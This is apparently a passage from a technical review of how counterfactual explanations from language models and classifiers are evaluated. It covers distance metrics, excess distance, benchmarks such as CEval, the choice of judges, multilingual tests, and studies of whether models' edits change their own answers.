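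Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters by comparing three distances on the same small neural network, which predicts first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. They look for the change that would bring each student's prediction to the average. The first student has a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0. With unscaled squared distance, the counterfactual lowers the grade average to 1.5 but the exam score only to 38.4, because grades cover a smaller range and changing them adds less to the distance. Another student gets an absurd counterfactual grade average of 8.4. With scaled squared distance, the first student's counterfactual has a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.0. With L1 and MAD, only the exam score changes, again to 34.0.

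### Excess distance and exact match

Closeness alone doesn't show whether a smaller change would have worked. Suppose a model predicts an income below $50,000 for a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree, and its counterfactual changes the age to 45 to get a higher prediction. Whether the distance of 0.095 between the two inputs is small depends on where the model's decision boundary lies.

Suppose, with an invented boundary, that the model answers "below" for people with a bachelor's degree at every age up to 32 and "above" from 33. At age 33 the distance is (3/79)/2 = 0.019. To show that nothing nearer works, a researcher only needs the model's answers for ages 28, 29, 31 and 32, since even the smallest change in education costs more. The formula for excess distance is:

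excess distance = d(original, counterfactual) − d(original, nearest valid counterfactual)

This gives 0.095 − 0.019 = 0.076. The model changed the age five times as much as it needed to. For someone much further from the boundary, 0.4 could be the smallest distance possible, and the excess would be zero. The average distance on a dataset therefore depends partly on how far its inputs lie from the boundary, so a lower average on one dataset than on another may not mean that the explanations are better.

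To find the nearest valid counterfactual in the income task, Mayne and colleagues collect the model's predictions for all 1,920 combinations. They also report exact match, the share of all inputs for which the model gives a nearest valid counterfactual. Exact match is stricter but cruder, because if the nearest valid answer is 33, an answer of 34 counts as a failure just as 96 would.

Both measures depend on the distance function. Suppose the model would also have answered "above" if this person had a master's degree at age 30. The table shows the distance for each change, with MAD and standard deviation calculated over a dataset that contains every combination of age and education once.

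| Change | Gower | L1 with MAD | Scaled L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30 to 33 | 0.019 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Age 30 to 45 | 0.095 | 0.75 | 9.74 |
| Bachelor's to master's | 0.022 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The nearest valid counterfactual is age 33 by the first two measures but the master's degree by scaled L2. The reply "33" would therefore not be an exact match by that last measure. If the dataset recorded ages in decades, the distance to 33 would fall to 0.04 and age 33 would be the nearest again. The first two measures agree closely here because every value is equally common. They could diverge on real data, where people cluster around certain ages and levels of education.

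### Which counterfactuals enter the average

Excess distance is undefined for invalid counterfactuals, so Mayne and colleagues average it over only the valid ones. This can make a poor model look good. In an invented example, two models each explain ten income predictions. The first always crosses the boundary but changes the input more than necessary. The second adds one year to each person's age, which works only for the one person who was a year short of the boundary.

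| | Bold model | Timid model |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 100% | 10% |
| Mean excess distance, valid counterfactuals only | 0.050 | 0 |
| Mean distance, all counterfactuals | 0.080 | 0.006 |
| Exact match | 0% | 10% |

The timid model's excess distance is perfect because the measure leaves out its nine failures. Averaging plain distance over every counterfactual includes them, but this also favours the timid model, because its failed changes are tiny. Even a model that returned the original unaltered would get a perfect closeness score. Exact match also favours the timid model here. Only validity shows that its explanations are nearly always false, so a closeness score means little without the validity beside it.

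Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores invalid counterfactuals, and they hope for new measures that cover both valid and invalid ones. One option would be to report the share of counterfactuals that are valid and within a given distance of the original input. Near-copies that don't change the prediction would then count as failures. Another option would be to compare two models only on inputs for which both produce valid counterfactuals, since their valid cases may otherwise differ in difficulty.

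Many editing programs add another kind of selection by writing several candidates and keeping one. When their program MiCE finds several successful edits, Ross and colleagues report the one with the smallest distance. Dobiczek and colleagues instead take up to five candidates and keep the one that the classifier assigns most confidently to the target, which probably favours edits well past the decision boundary. Their averages also include failures, though they found no major differences when they counted only successes. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) compares several programs by taking the nearest valid candidate from each. This gives its own method an advantage, because that method directly minimises whichever distance determines the score, while the other programs were trained to minimise something else. In their survey of text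 counterfactuals, Wang and colleagues warn that comparing filtered with unfiltered outputs can bias an evaluation.

### Testing for minimality in open text

Excess distance cannot be calculated for ordinary text because the nearest valid edit is unknown. As a partial substitute, Filandrianos and colleagues gave the counterfactual back to the editor and asked it to reverse the answer again.

Suppose the editor turns review A, which the classifier calls negative, into review B, which it calls positive. The editor then receives B and produces C, which should be negative. A is itself a negative review, at a known distance from B, so a perfect editor would never need to go further than A. If C is further from B than A is, a better edit existed and the editor missed it. They call the shortfall inconsistency, where f is the editor:

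inc(f, x) = max(0, d(f(f(x)), f(x)) − d(f(x), x))

In the review about hints, the rewrite is five word edits from the original. If the editor received the rewrite and returned a negative version eight edits away, the inconsistency would be three, since restoring the original would take only five. Repeating the process for n rounds and averaging the results gives inc@n, the average number of word edits the editor is known to have made beyond those needed. Filandrianos and colleagues ran ten rounds with three editors (MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler) on film reviews and newsgroup posts. In one example, MiCE changed "This movie was fantastic!" to "This movie was awful!", and its edit back introduced a stray space, so the result was worse than restoring the original.

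The argument assumes that the distance is the same in both directions and that every edit is reversible. B must also be valid, because otherwise A and B have the same label and A is not a solution. Edit distance is the same in both directions, but BARTScore would not be.

A positive score proves that the editor missed a better edit, but a score of zero doesn't prove that its edits were good. The second edit may have been too small to change the answer. An editor can also overshoot by the same amount each way. If the income model moved the age from 30 to 45, and then back to 30 when asked to reverse the answer, its inconsistency would be zero, although raising the age to 33 would have been enough.

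## Which datasets and benchmarks are used, and can their scores be compared?

The score for a set of counterfactuals depends on the texts used, whose answer has to change, and what counts as a success. A benchmark fixes all three so that researchers can compare methods of writing counterfactuals. Most benchmarks for text test whether a separate classifier's answer changes, so a language model can do well on them without being able to explain its own answers.

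### CEval and its fixed classifiers

Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024) built the *CEval* benchmark because earlier papers had used such different datasets and metrics that nobody could tell which method was best. Its classifier is BERT, a small language model that researchers often train to sort texts. One version labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 89% accuracy. Another decides whether one sentence in the SNLI dataset follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 90% accuracy. The IMDB part contains 488 reviews, each rewritten once by a crowd worker and once by an expert. The SNLI part has only crowd workers' rewrites.

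The paper compares these human rewrites with the output of four programs. MiCE replaces the words that most affect BERT's answer and searches for the fewest replacements needed to change that answer. GBDA is an adversarial attack, a method for fooling a classifier, adapted to keep the text fluent. Both can use BERT while they edit. CREST checks its edits with a different model, and Llama 2 is given only the text and a prompt with one worked example.

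| | Llama 2 | MiCE | GBDA | CREST | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: flip rate | 70% | 100% | 97% | 71% | 85% |
| IMDB: tokens edited | 73.9 | 38.5 | 46.1 | 70.5 | 25.0 |
| IMDB: text quality (1 to 5) | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.30 | 2.27 | 2.93 |
| SNLI: flip rate | 39% | 85% | 94% | 39% | 75% |
| SNLI: tokens edited | 6.15 | 5.64 | 4.85 | 3.53 | 4.06 |
| SNLI: text quality (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.33 | 2.16 | 2.72 | 3.58 |

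On IMDB, Llama 2 edited about three times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the crowd workers, but its rewrites succeeded less often. The distances cover only successful rewrites, so CREST's low distance on SNLI describes only the 39% of its edits that changed BERT's answer. These may have been the easy cases.

The paper attributes people's frequent failures at this simple task to the classifier, and a rough calculation supports this. The human editors were changing the label that people would give, but the flip rate counts changes in BERT's answer. If BERT wrongly classifies a favourable review as negative, then correctly classifies the unfavourable rewrite as negative, its answer hasn't changed, so a good rewrite counts as a failure. On a task with two labels, a flawless rewrite changes BERT's answer only if BERT classifies both texts correctly or both incorrectly. If its errors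 were independent and it was 89% accurate on each text, flawless rewrites would succeed 0.89² + 0.11² = 80% of the time, close to the experts' 81%. MiCE's perfect score therefore doesn't mean it edits better than people, since it could keep editing until BERT's answer changed, whether or not the new answer was correct.

CEval also measures how much each rewrite raises the probability that BERT gives to the target label, which distinguishes near misses from complete failures. Llama 2 and CREST had the same flip rate on SNLI, but Llama 2 raised the target label's probability by 0.33 on average and CREST by only 0.10. A bigger increase isn't always better for an explanation, because a minimal counterfactual should be close to the decision boundary. MiCE was the only method that produced a noticeable number of reviews there, with a probability near one half.

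The diversity score has a similar problem. It measures how much two counterfactuals for the same text differ, and it had a correlation of 0.93 with distance from the original. Making Llama 2's choice of words more random raised its diversity score on IMDB from 28 to 62 but left most other scores almost unchanged.

ChatGPT rated the text quality of each rewrite (its grammar, cohesiveness and fluency) and scored Llama 2's writing above that of the human editors. Llama 2's rewrites also had lower perplexity, which means that their text was more predictable to a language model, in this case GPT-2. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer suggest investigating whether language models are biased as judges of writing.

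Some evidence suggests that perplexity is a poor guide to fluency. In their study of Federal Reserve texts, Dobiczek and colleagues collected 1,500 fluency ratings from native English speakers. PPLM had the best average perplexity, 37 against 101 for RELITC, but the raters put PPLM last and RELITC first. They tended to prefer texts with fewer edits. Central bank employees, who rated only five examples, agreed with the native speakers about fluency but found none of the three programs' output very plausible. RELITC in particular misused specialist terms. Polyjuice had the best average for plausibility, 2.45 on a scale of 1 to 5, and no automatic measure correlated significantly with these ratings.

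### Chatbots explaining another classifier

Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, tested whether chatbots could write counterfactuals without worked examples. Seven models from OpenAI and Meta had to explain the predictions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on IMDB, SNLI and AG News (news articles on four topics). The prompt gave the text, DistilBERT's prediction and the target label, but the models could not query DistilBERT to check their edits.

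The direct prompt asked only for the counterfactual. The rationale-guided prompt had the model first list the words that led to DistilBERT's answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, with edit distance given as a share of the longer text's length.

| Dataset | Flip rate, direct | Flip rate, guided | Distance, direct | Distance, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.6% | 93.6% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
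| AG News | 90.1% | 62.5% | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| SNLI | 79.4% | 66.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Asking the models to name the important words first usually made their edits smaller but less likely to flip the label. Across seven models and three datasets, this guided prompt gave a smaller average distance in 20 of 21 comparisons and a lower flip rate in 17. The drop in flip rate varied a lot. With GPT-4 on IMDB, the flip rate fell only from 99.6% to 97.2%, while the distance fell from 0.23 to 0.14. The listed words were guesses about which words affected DistilBERT's predictions, since the models had no information about how it worked.

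Edits much smaller than the chatbots' could often change DistilBERT's answer. BAE, an adversarial program that swaps in words suggested by BERT, changed the answer for 80% of the IMDB reviews, with an average distance of 0.04. Many of the chatbots' edits were therefore probably far from minimal, although some of BAE's substitutions may have exploited quirks of the classifier that would mean little to a reader.

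### Counterfactuals in six languages

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the counterfactuals, and a multilingual version of BERT was the classifier. The datasets were XNLI, which has the same task as SNLI, and SIB200, where the task is to identify which of seven topics a sentence belongs to.

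The models either edited the sentence in its original language or wrote an English counterfactual and then translated it. Direct edits changed BERT's answer 34% to 51% of the time on XNLI and 73% to 92% of the time on SIB200. Translating from English usually raised this flip rate but moved the text further from the original. For Llama 3.3 on XNLI in Swahili, translation raised the flip rate from 34% to 45%, still below the 51% for its English counterfactuals, and lowered the embedding similarity to the original from 0.89 to 0.34.

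Translating the edited English sentence into Swahili inevitably loses some similarity to the original. Even if the edit changes only one word, the translation rewords the whole sentence, adding differences that have nothing to do with BERT's answer. The measured loss may be too large if the encoder represents Swahili poorly. Direct edits keep most of the original words, so they could score well even with a weak encoder, but a translation scores well only if the encoder gives paraphrases similar representations.

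The most common error was returning the original text unchanged, in 6.7% of cases on SIB200 and 2.1% on XNLI. Copying lowers validity but raises average closeness. Other counterfactuals contradicted themselves, or added a "not" that failed to change the label. Some were in the wrong language, especially when the models should have written Arabic or Swahili. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) describes a similar problem with GPT-4, which, when asked to reverse the sentiment of messages that mixed languages, often translated them into English or rewrote them in standard Swahili.

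The high flip rates for Arabic on SIB200 may reflect an erratic classifier more than good counterfactuals. The rates were 88% or 89% for all three models, but BERT classified only 38% of the Arabic sentences correctly. The models received a target topic, but any change of topic counted as a success, so a classifier that picked one of seven topics at random would produce a flip rate of 6/7, or 86%. If only the target topic counted, random answers would succeed 14% of the time.

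### Changing the label that people would give

Two earlier studies assessed counterfactuals as training data for other models, which requires a change in the correct label.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite labelled examples from eight datasets. They trained small models on 5 to 50 original examples per class, with and without the rewrites, and measured the quality of the rewrites by the difference in performance. On sentiment, where GPT-3.5 was about 93% accurate, the rewrites improved the small models by about 11 percentage points. On TACRED, where the task is to identify the relation between two things named in a sentence, GPT-3.5 scored only 22% and its rewrites made the small models about 4 points worse.

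For example, in another relation dataset, GPT-3.5 changed a sentence about a flight that "departs from an airport" so that the flight arrives at one. The new sentence is sensible, but GPT-3.5 labelled the relation backwards, as if the flight were the destination of the airport. A model trained on such a rewrite learns from a wrong label. The rewrite might still be a valid counterfactual explanation of some classifier, but the training score can't measure that.

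In the other study, *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024), Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues compared several models on three tasks and measured both the properties of the counterfactuals and their value as training data. They also used GPT-4 as a judge and found that it preferred its own counterfactuals. They suspect that its safety training is the reason, because GPT-4's own texts contained no harmful content. The multilingual study later reused their prompt.

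The models in both studies are much weaker than current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Who decides whether the label has changed?

When a counterfactual is meant to change the correct label, someone has to decide what the new text's correct label is. Asking people is slow, so researchers usually ask a model. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of judge matters. Five models wrote counterfactuals for AG News, SNLI and SST2 (film reviews), and 15 models and 90 people then acted as judges. For each dataset, the table shows the share of 45 counterfactuals whose label each judge considered flipped. Qwen2.5 14B wrote all the counterfactuals in the table, using the guided method of Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

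| Judge | AG News | SST2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the dataset | 27% | 87% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, the writer | 58% | 93% | 84% |
| Phi-4, an unrelated model | 71% | 93% | 87% |
| People | 84% | 58% | 100% |

On AG News, the flip rate for the same texts is 27% or 84%, depending on the judge. No simple correction would fix this, because the models found fewer flips than people did on two datasets and more on the third. Accuracy on unedited texts doesn't make a model a good judge either. BERT was the most accurate of these three models on unedited AG News articles, but its results on the edited ones were the furthest from people's.

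Some of the texts have no clear label. In one example, Llama 3 70B had to turn a baseball report into business news. It replaced "batters" with "deals" and "innings" with "quarters", but left the pitcher Randy Johnson helping the Arizona Diamondbacks beat the New York Mets. One judge, a version of Llama trained to reason step by step, first called the result sports and then settled on business, though either label is defensible.

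The judges that agreed best with people were from a different model family than the writer and had no special training on the dataset. Even the best judge differed from people by about 23 percentage points on average. The human figures may also be unreliable. People counted every SNLI counterfactual as flipped, for all five writers and both prompting methods, although agreement between annotators was only moderate across the study (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The paper suggests that conspicuous new words may have swayed the annotators.

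The study also gives a reason to doubt that labels are correct just because training on them improves a classifier. When the researchers trained a new BERT classifier on the counterfactuals for AG News and SST2, labels from BERT and its relative RoBERTa generally helped it most, even though they agreed poorly with people's labels. The paper says this is probably because the labelling models and the new classifier had similar designs. A training gain can therefore reflect the similarity between two models more than whether people would accept the labels.

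Only the model being explained can judge a counterfactual explanation, so the recommendation to use an independent judge does not apply here. The choice of judge matters in the multilingual study, where many SIB200 counterfactuals changed BERT's answer without changing the topic enough to change the correct label.

### Which scores can be compared?

The table summarises the main tests. Two of them, by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) and by Mayne and colleagues, examine explanations of a model's own predictions.

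| Study | Whose answer must change | What counts as success | Closeness measure | Can it check minimality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEval | BERT | any change | tokens edited, successes only | no |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | DistilBERT | any change | edit distance and embeddings | no |
| *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* | multilingual BERT | any change | embeddings | no |
| Dobiczek and colleagues | RoBERTa | target label | edit distances and embeddings | no |
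| Li and colleagues | none | better training results | none | no |
| *Truth or Twist?* | the judge's, against the human label | any change | none | no |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | the writer's own | target label | edit distance, successes only | no |
| Mayne and colleagues | the writer's own | target label | Gower's distance | yes, by trying every input |

The most serious mistake would be to read a score from the first four rows as a measure of how well a model explains itself. GPT-4o changed DistilBERT's answer on 99.6% of film reviews, but this doesn't show whether GPT-4o can explain its own decisions. Training gains and human-label flip rates don't measure self-explanation either.

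Scores on the same dataset aren't necessarily comparable. On IMDB, Llama 2 has a flip rate of 70% in CEval, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues report between 51% and 77% for two sizes of Llama 2, depending on the prompt. The two papers use different classifiers, prompts and selections of reviews. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use only texts that the classifier labelled correctly. In the earlier calculation for CEval, that restriction alone would raise the expected flip rate of flawless rewrites from 80% to 89%, because it removes the cases where BERT mislabels the original.

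Flip rates are not comparable between tasks with different numbers of labels, especially when any change of label counts as a flip. An edit with no particular target label can succeed by producing any of six other labels when there are seven topics, but only one when there are two sentiments.

Distances are even harder to compare. CEval reports a distance of 25 tokens, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues report 0.14 in a different unit, and converting one to the other would require the length of every text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe their distance as measuring word edits but define it by single-character edits, so its unit is uncertain. CEval averages over successes only, so its figure cannot be compared with an average that includes failures and copies. The safest comparisons are between methods that edited the same texts for the same classifier within one study.

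## How often do models' counterfactuals change their own answers on ordinary text?

Success depends heavily on the task. Most models with at least 7 billion parameters can rewrite a film review so that their own verdict changes, but they almost never do the same with a school arithmetic problem. Three research groups have measured this with versions of the self-consistency check, in which the model receives its own rewritten text as a new input. Their results differ on how much larger models help, and on whether naming the important words before editing helps. No model in these studies has more than 72 billion parameters and most date from 2024, so the strongest current models may fail less often.

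### Seven models on six tasks

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) is the broadest of these studies. It tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (Llama, Mistral and Gemma), plus a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Each model first answered the original question. The researchers then picked a different answer at random as the target and asked the model for an edit that would produce it. In the arithmetic task, the target was the model's answer plus a random number from 1 to 10. An edit succeeded only if it changed the model's answer to the target.

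The table shows the results when the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual and tested it in a fresh context. Distance is the edit distance as a percentage of the longer text's length, and it covers valid counterfactuals only.

| Task | Validity, lowest to highest | Median validity | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of one-sentence film reviews (SST2) | 42–99% | 94% | 59% |
| Yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as a loan (DiscrimEval) | 33–90% | 84% | 30% |
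| Sentiment of financial tweets | 65–88% | 82% | 45% |
| How two sentences are related (MGNLI) | 23–91% | 72% | 38% |
| Income above $50,000, from a description (FolkTexts) | 0–100% | 53% | 13% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0–13% | 4% | 6% |

The film reviews have both the highest validity and the largest distances, largely because they are short, whereas the right edit to an arithmetic problem may change one digit in a paragraph. Distances are more informative when compared within a task. On the yes-or-no decisions, three models each had 84% validity, but their average distances were 14%, 23% and 30%. At least two of them therefore probably changed more than they needed to, though only tests on tabular inputs can establish the smallest sufficient change.

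Some of the lowest scores come from very few texts. The smaller Gemma model often returned a single punctuation mark or a fragment, which the researchers excluded. On the income task, it produced a usable counterfactual for only one of 500 inputs (0.2%), so its validity of 0% means little. On the yes-or-no decisions, it produced a usable counterfactual 16% of the time and 37% of those were valid, so only about 6% of all its attempts gave a valid explanation.

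Even without Gemma's single text, validity on the income task ranges from 6% for the smaller Llama to 100% for the larger Gemma. The inputs describe a person with details such as age, education and occupation, and it is easy to guess which changes would suggest a higher income. The difficulty is judging how large a change would alter this particular model's answer.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also compared the average lengths of valid and invalid counterfactuals, to see whether invalid ones could be spotted without testing them. The difference was large in some cases, such as 81% for the smaller Mistral on film reviews, but it was below 20% in 28 of the 41 combinations of model and task with a result. Length would therefore be an unreliable warning sign, and a user can find out more by giving the model the edited text.

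### Why arithmetic is so difficult

On a task with two labels, a model that changes enough of the text will usually reach the target. An arithmetic problem needs an exact edit, because only one of indefinitely many numbers is the correct answer. The model also has to solve the edited problem, and in this study it had to do so without writing out its working.

A model can make mistakes both in editing a problem and in solving the edited version. In one of the study's examples, a problem about jelly beans, the target answer was 25. The model's edit made the correct answer 22, and the model then answered 26. Changing the quantity to 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25.

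Validity depends on the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. If the model had miscalculated by 3 instead of 4, it would have answered 25 and its counterfactual would have been valid. The edit to 3.5 pounds would have failed if the model had then got the sum wrong. A model that makes arithmetic mistakes would have to predict them to be sure that its counterfactuals are valid.

A model that always calculates correctly could do well on this task without knowing anything about itself. It could work out which edit makes the correct answer 25 and rely on getting the sum right later. For strong models, a high score would therefore be evidence of arithmetic skill more than of self-knowledge.

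### What happens when the earlier conversation stays in view

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran the final step twice, once in a fresh context and once with the original prediction and the request for a counterfactual still in the conversation. The table shows the validity of two models' counterfactuals under both conditions.

| Task | Mistral Small 24B, fresh context | Mistral Small 24B, conversation in view | Llama 3.3 70B, fresh context | Llama 3.3 70B, conversation in view |
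|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 98% | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| Yes-or-no decisions | 84% | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Financial tweets | 82% | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| Sentence pairs | 84% | 98% | 87% | 69% |
| Income | 53% | 99% | 67% | 99% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 86% | 13% | 61% |

Mistral's validity on arithmetic rises from 0% to 86%. The edited problems are the same in both conditions, and the earlier messages don't help to solve them. But those messages do contain the target number, which the model was most likely repeating. In the jelly-bean problem, this would mean answering 25, the number in the request, although the correct answer was 22.

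Leaving the conversation in view can also lower validity, as it did for Llama on four of the six tasks. Perhaps Llama tended to repeat its first answer, though the published figures don't show which wrong answers it gave. Across the 42 pairings of seven models with six tasks, validity rose in 25, fell in 13 and stayed the same in four, so no standard correction could convert between scores measured with and without the conversation in view.

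This matters because ordinary users would naturally check a counterfactual by pasting it into the same chat and asking for a new answer. Nearly all of Mistral's counterfactuals on the income task would have passed that check, though about half were false.

Kalyvas and colleagues let the model see the earlier conversation while it wrote the edit, but used a separate prompt for the final classification. This raised validity in 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, compared with requesting the edit separately, and average validity rose from 62% to 65%. The improvement can't come from copying the target, because the model no longer sees the target when it classifies the edited text.

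### Finding the right words without finding a replacement

Randl and colleagues tested three small models on two tasks. The models judged the sentiment of 200 excerpts from film reviews, each one to three sentences long, and classified the titles of 200 official food recalls into six types of hazard: biological, allergens, chemical, foreign bodies, fraud, and problems of taste, smell or appearance. Any change of answer counted as a success. Similarity in the table is the measure that counts matching words in the same order, averaged over valid counterfactuals, with 1 for identical texts.

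| Model | Food recalls: validity | Food recalls: similarity | Film reviews: validity | Film reviews: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11% | 0.95 | 39% | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 41% | 0.94 | 95% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 0.97 | 94% | 0.85 |

The models failed on the food recalls for a more basic reason, even though having six possible answers and accepting any change might make the task easier. Given a recall for salmonella, the Gemma models tended to put the word in bold type, and Llama tended to replace it with "E. coli", which is also a biological hazard. Both edits targeted the key word but did not replace it with evidence for a different answer.

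The wording of the request probably contributed to the lower validity on the hazard task. The researchers asked for a version that would "flip your assessment", which is clear when the only options are positive and negative, but with six hazards the model has to choose the new one itself. Randl and colleagues suggest that naming a target class would raise validity.

A second test supports the idea that Llama could find the important words. The researchers hid words from the recall titles, starting with those the model had changed in its counterfactuals, and checked how soon the model's classification changed. By this test, Llama's edits were a good guide to which words its answer depended on, even though 71% of its counterfactuals were invalid. Gemma's edits were among the worst guides in the comparison.

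On film text, Gemma 2B succeeded less than half as often as Llama and changed far more of the text, even when it succeeded. These results therefore show no trade-off between validity and closeness across models.

In *Mind the Gap*, the 2025 extension of this work to larger models, Randl and colleagues again found that counterfactuals were not always valid. To fix this, they ask the model for several candidates, with randomness set high so that they differ, and keep one that passes the validity check. They also give a formula for estimating how many tries this will take. The method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard method that estimates each word's contribution by running the model on many partial versions of the text.

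If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Llama's 29% success rate on food recalls, nine tries would give a 95% chance of a valid counterfactual. At Gemma 2B's 11%, it would take 26. But assuming independence is optimistic. If Llama always succeeded on 29% of the titles and never on the rest, more tries would not help.

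Resampling gives the user a true statement about the model's behaviour, but only because the validity check filters out invalid counterfactuals. A model with no insight into its own answers could therefore still produce valid explanations this way, given enough attempts.

### Do larger models do better?

To answer this question, Kalyvas and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the results for a direct request. Closeness is the similarity score based on edit distance, so a higher score means a smaller change.

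| Model | Films: validity | Films: closeness | e-SNLI: validity | e-SNLI: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 0.50 | 22% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 0.75 | 21% | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 0.70 | 65% | 0.76 |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 0.88 | 87% | 0.78 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 0.61 | 53% | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 0.80 | 55% | 0.74 |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 0.73 | 80% | 0.79 |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 0.81 | 84% | 0.75 |
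| Qwen 32B | 92% | 0.74 | 95% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 0.78 | 94% | 0.77 |

Larger models were much better at changing their own answers, but only slightly better at doing so with small edits. Over all 60 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the rank correlation between model size and validity was 0.87, where 1 would mean that validity always rose with size. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The correlation between size and closeness was only 0.32, and between size and similarity of meaning it was 0.16.

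The gain of 12 points per doubling of model size is an average, and the gains shrink as models get larger. On film reviews, going from Llama 1B to 3B, about one and a half doublings, raised validity by 41 points. Going from 8B to 70B, about three doublings, raised it by 2 points. Validity cannot exceed 100%, so the trend is of little use for predicting validity in models larger than these.

It is also unclear which ability raises the flip rate in larger models. Llama 1B typically changed about half of each film review, yet its verdict changed only 3% of the time. A model that gives nearly every review the same verdict would get this result however well it edited. Kalyvas and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger models being better at finding what supports their decisions, but larger models are also better at classifying text and following instructions, which would also raise the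 flip rate.

In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' table of results, with direct prompting, the larger model of a pair produced valid counterfactuals more often than the smaller one in 12 of 18 comparisons and less often in five, with one tie. Yet they write that the smaller models tended to do better, except on sentence pairs, where they say the larger Gemma did better. In the table, the larger Gemma's validity on sentence pairs is 23% and the smaller one's is 91%. The passage would match the table if "smaller" and "larger" were swapped, so they probably mixed up the two words.

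Size still has a less regular effect in the table than in Kalyvas and colleagues' study. Across both ways of prompting, the larger Llama did better in all 12 comparisons, the larger Gemma in 10 and the larger Mistral in only three. Part of the reason is that the smallest model here has 7 billion parameters, while much of the improvement in the other study came below that size. Randl and colleagues' results fit this pattern, rising from 39% to 95% on film reviews between Gemma 2B and 7B. The two Mistral models also belong to different product lines, so they differ in more than size, while Kalyvas and colleagues chose model families with consistent designs.

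### Edits that look convincing

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured whether models edit the words that people consider important. Both of their datasets include passages that human annotators marked as evidence for the correct label. The measure, Evidence-Supported Modification Precision, is the share of a model's edits that fall inside those passages:

ESMP = edits inside marked passages / all edits

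One prompt in the study uses the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Suppose annotators marked "dull, predictable" and "failed to engage". One rewrite in the study replaces "dull" with "engaging", "predictable" with "enjoyable" and "failed" with "managed". All three edits are inside the marked passages, so the score is 3/3, or 1. Another rewrite makes the same first two replacements but changes "failed to engage the audience" to "pleasantly surprising". This affects seven words of the original in total, of which "the" and "audience" are unmarked, so the score is 5/7, or 0.71.

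The measure is a form of precision, so it doesn't penalise a model for leaving marked words unchanged. Kalyvas and colleagues chose this because rewarding coverage would encourage longer edits. The score also doesn't depend on whether the answer changes, so a model that replaced "dull" with "boring" would still get 1.

Scores rose with model size (correlation 0.78). The scores need a baseline because even random edits sometimes fall inside a marked passage. With a direct request, Llama 1B scored 0.33 on film reviews even though its counterfactuals almost never changed its answer, and the best score any model reached with any prompt was 0.61.

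In rationale-guided prompting, the model lists the words behind its prediction and changes only those. Compared with a direct request, this increased overlap with human evidence in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and closeness in 15. The figures only partly support Kalyvas and colleagues' report that it also lowered validity. Guided prompting averaged 63% validity, below the 65% for keeping the conversation in view but about the same as the 62% for the direct request. Its validity was higher than the direct request's in 11 of the 20 combinations.

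The drop is clear for the three largest Qwen models, whose validity fell on both datasets. These are the results for Qwen 32B on film reviews:

| | Direct request | Rationale-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human evidence | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Closeness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Validity | 92% | 82% |

The guided counterfactuals are false more than twice as often as the others, 18% of the time compared with 8%. Someone who read both sets would probably still prefer the guided ones, because they make smaller changes and more of those changes involve words that a person would blame for the verdict. Readers therefore can't tell from a small edit or a sensible choice of words whether the model would have answered differently. Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that the guided edits reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision process. Many of the failures may have a simpler explanation.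 If a long review contains a dozen unfavourable remarks and the model lists and changes only four, the rest may keep the verdict negative.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found a more general drop in validity: guided prompting lowered it in 30 of their 42 combinations of model and task and raised it in 11. Valid edits became smaller in 21 cases and larger in 16, so unlike in the other study, validity often fell without the edits getting closer to the original. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had chatbots explain a separate classifier, guided prompting also usually lowered validity, but it nearly always made the edits smaller.

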